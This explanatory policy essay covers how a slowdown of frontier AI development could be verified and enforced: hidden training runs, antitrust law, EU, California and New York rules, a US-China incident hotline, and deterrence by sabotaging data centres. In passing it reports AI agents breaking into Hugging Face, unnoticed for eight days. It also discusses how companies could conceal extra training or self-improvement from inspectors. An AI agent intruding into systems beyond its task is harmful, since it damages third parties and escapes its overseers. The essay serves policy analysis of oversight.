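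A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, would rather base pacing on perplexity than on computing power, because a perplexity limit would catch a more efficient method once somebody had used it to pretrain a better model. But it would not reveal that a company had discovered the method and was saving it for the end of a pause.

Small amounts of extra training are also easy to hide. MIRI's draft would ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model, but 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about three days. They would draw around 1.4 megawatts, about as much power as many ordinary industrial sites use.

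Inspectors would need help from people who know the work. They could interview researchers, watch for specialists who suddenly stop publishing, and reward employees who report violations. These methods work better in countries where employees can safely speak to outsiders. They would also intrude on much legitimate research. A limit on large training runs therefore seems more realistic than a ban on certain research, though the limit would become less effective each year.

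### When rivals agree to compete less

American companies would face a legal obstacle even if they could check each other's compliance. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise between rivals to delay better products could easily look like an agreement to limit output, and anyone it harmed could sue for three times their losses.

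A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them, since common technical standards can help customers and new companies.

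The companies can reduce the legal risk in several ways. They can jointly ask Congress for a law, which competition law generally allows. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer would not bind private plaintiffs. They could give sensitive information to an independent evaluator instead of exchanging it directly. The safest solution is a law requiring every company to meet the same limit, or an exemption like the one Amodei wants. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards gives governments no specific role, so it probably carries more legal risk.

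### Which rules can stop a model

The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. But the Act largely excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop its developer from training it further or selling it elsewhere.

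California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If a company's framework promised a pause, the state could fine it for breaking the promise. The company could avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first, as long as it published and explained the change.

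New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure.

| Rule | Express power to stop training | Express power to stop a release | Largest penalty |
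|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, in the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | No | No | None |

Under the compliance condition, the state penalties are weak for a large company. Anthropic, with revenue of $81 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. If breaking a rule would earn it $100 million, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least about 99%. The maximum European fine, about $2.4 billion, would deter the same violation at a 4% chance of detection. Bad publicity and lawsuits also discourage cheating in both cases, but they are less predictable.

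The White House Accord relies on those less predictable costs. The Associated Press reports that it provides for controls, audits and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Altman hopes that companies will use it to discuss perplexity, but a company could refuse to accept a limit without breaking the accord.

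Export controls can work faster than a new law, and the federal government used them in June to briefly ban two Anthropic models. But they are meant for technology that reaches foreigners, so they are a poor basis for stopping a training run in an American data centre that nobody abroad can use.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

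The channel guards more against a mistaken response than against cheating. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. A quick warning could help prevent retaliation. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

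In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the channel would first require each country to make its main AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

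Those arrangements are still incomplete. The United States relies mainly on state laws for incident reports. China already requires security assessments for some generative AI services, as Observer notes, but much of the emphasis in its rules is on political content and social stability. Governments also cannot report incidents that companies have not noticed. OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so even a perfect hotline could not have carried a warning about it in the first week.

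Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to check, since a software update could remove the human approval step from a weapon without changing its appearance.

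*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reported that the next official dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government is known to have announced a result. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful even without an agreement to slow down, since inspectors from both countries would eventually need to understand each other's tests.

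Few specialists expect much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can support now. Kyle Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

### Why China might refuse inspections

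Beijing has voiced concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to keep China from catching up, Observer reports. The new American chip restrictions did little to ease that concern, since they came two days before the Shenzhen summit. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between Trump and Xi, according to Hindustan Times.

Verification is harder because a full count of China's chips would show Washington which of its export controls were working and which smuggled chips to trace. It would also give the American military a list of important data centres. Beijing might well refuse a count for these reasons, even if it intended to obey the limit. Washington could offer to leave China's existing chips alone, or accept a count by a third party that published only totals, but either would mean giving up information it wants.

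China could also punish American violations. Days after the summit, it extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that companies need for products from chips to military equipment. Each country can therefore punish the other for cheating without going to war. But both already use these threats in trade disputes, so a penalty for breaking an AI agreement might be hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining.

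### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose a way to discourage a race without relying on trust. If one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to destroy anything it built.

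*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that could give it dominance over them. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. It argues that the major powers are already in this situation, since a large data centre is an easy target and no country could safely let a rival become unbeatable. To make the threat less dangerous, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and be more open about their projects.

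Sabotage raises L in the compliance condition and can also deprive a country of the gain from cheating. It doesn't require a treaty, an inspectorate or friendly relations. It might also help bring about an agreement, because a country that expected its project to be sabotaged would give up little by promising not to start it.

But a country that threatens sabotage still has to know when to carry it out. Spies would also struggle to see the work that inspectors find hardest to detect. A company could begin recursive self-improvement in a data centre that was already running, and from outside it might look like ordinary research. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the alarms were false, so a government that bombed a data centre on such evidence would usually be attacking a country that had kept to the agreement.

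Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. Waiting could mean losing the chance, so governments would be tempted to act early and on weak evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make countries quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

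The target might also retaliate. A cyberattack that ruined a few weeks of training might not provoke a military response, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably would. Leaders could misread a limited attack on a data centre as the start of a larger war, especially if the armed forces also used the site. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce civilian deaths but might make an attack more tempting.

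Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a weaker deterrent. If a training run fails and its developer blames a software fault, the rival government learns nothing about the consequences of racing. The developer would probably fix the fault, improve its security and try again more secretly, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.
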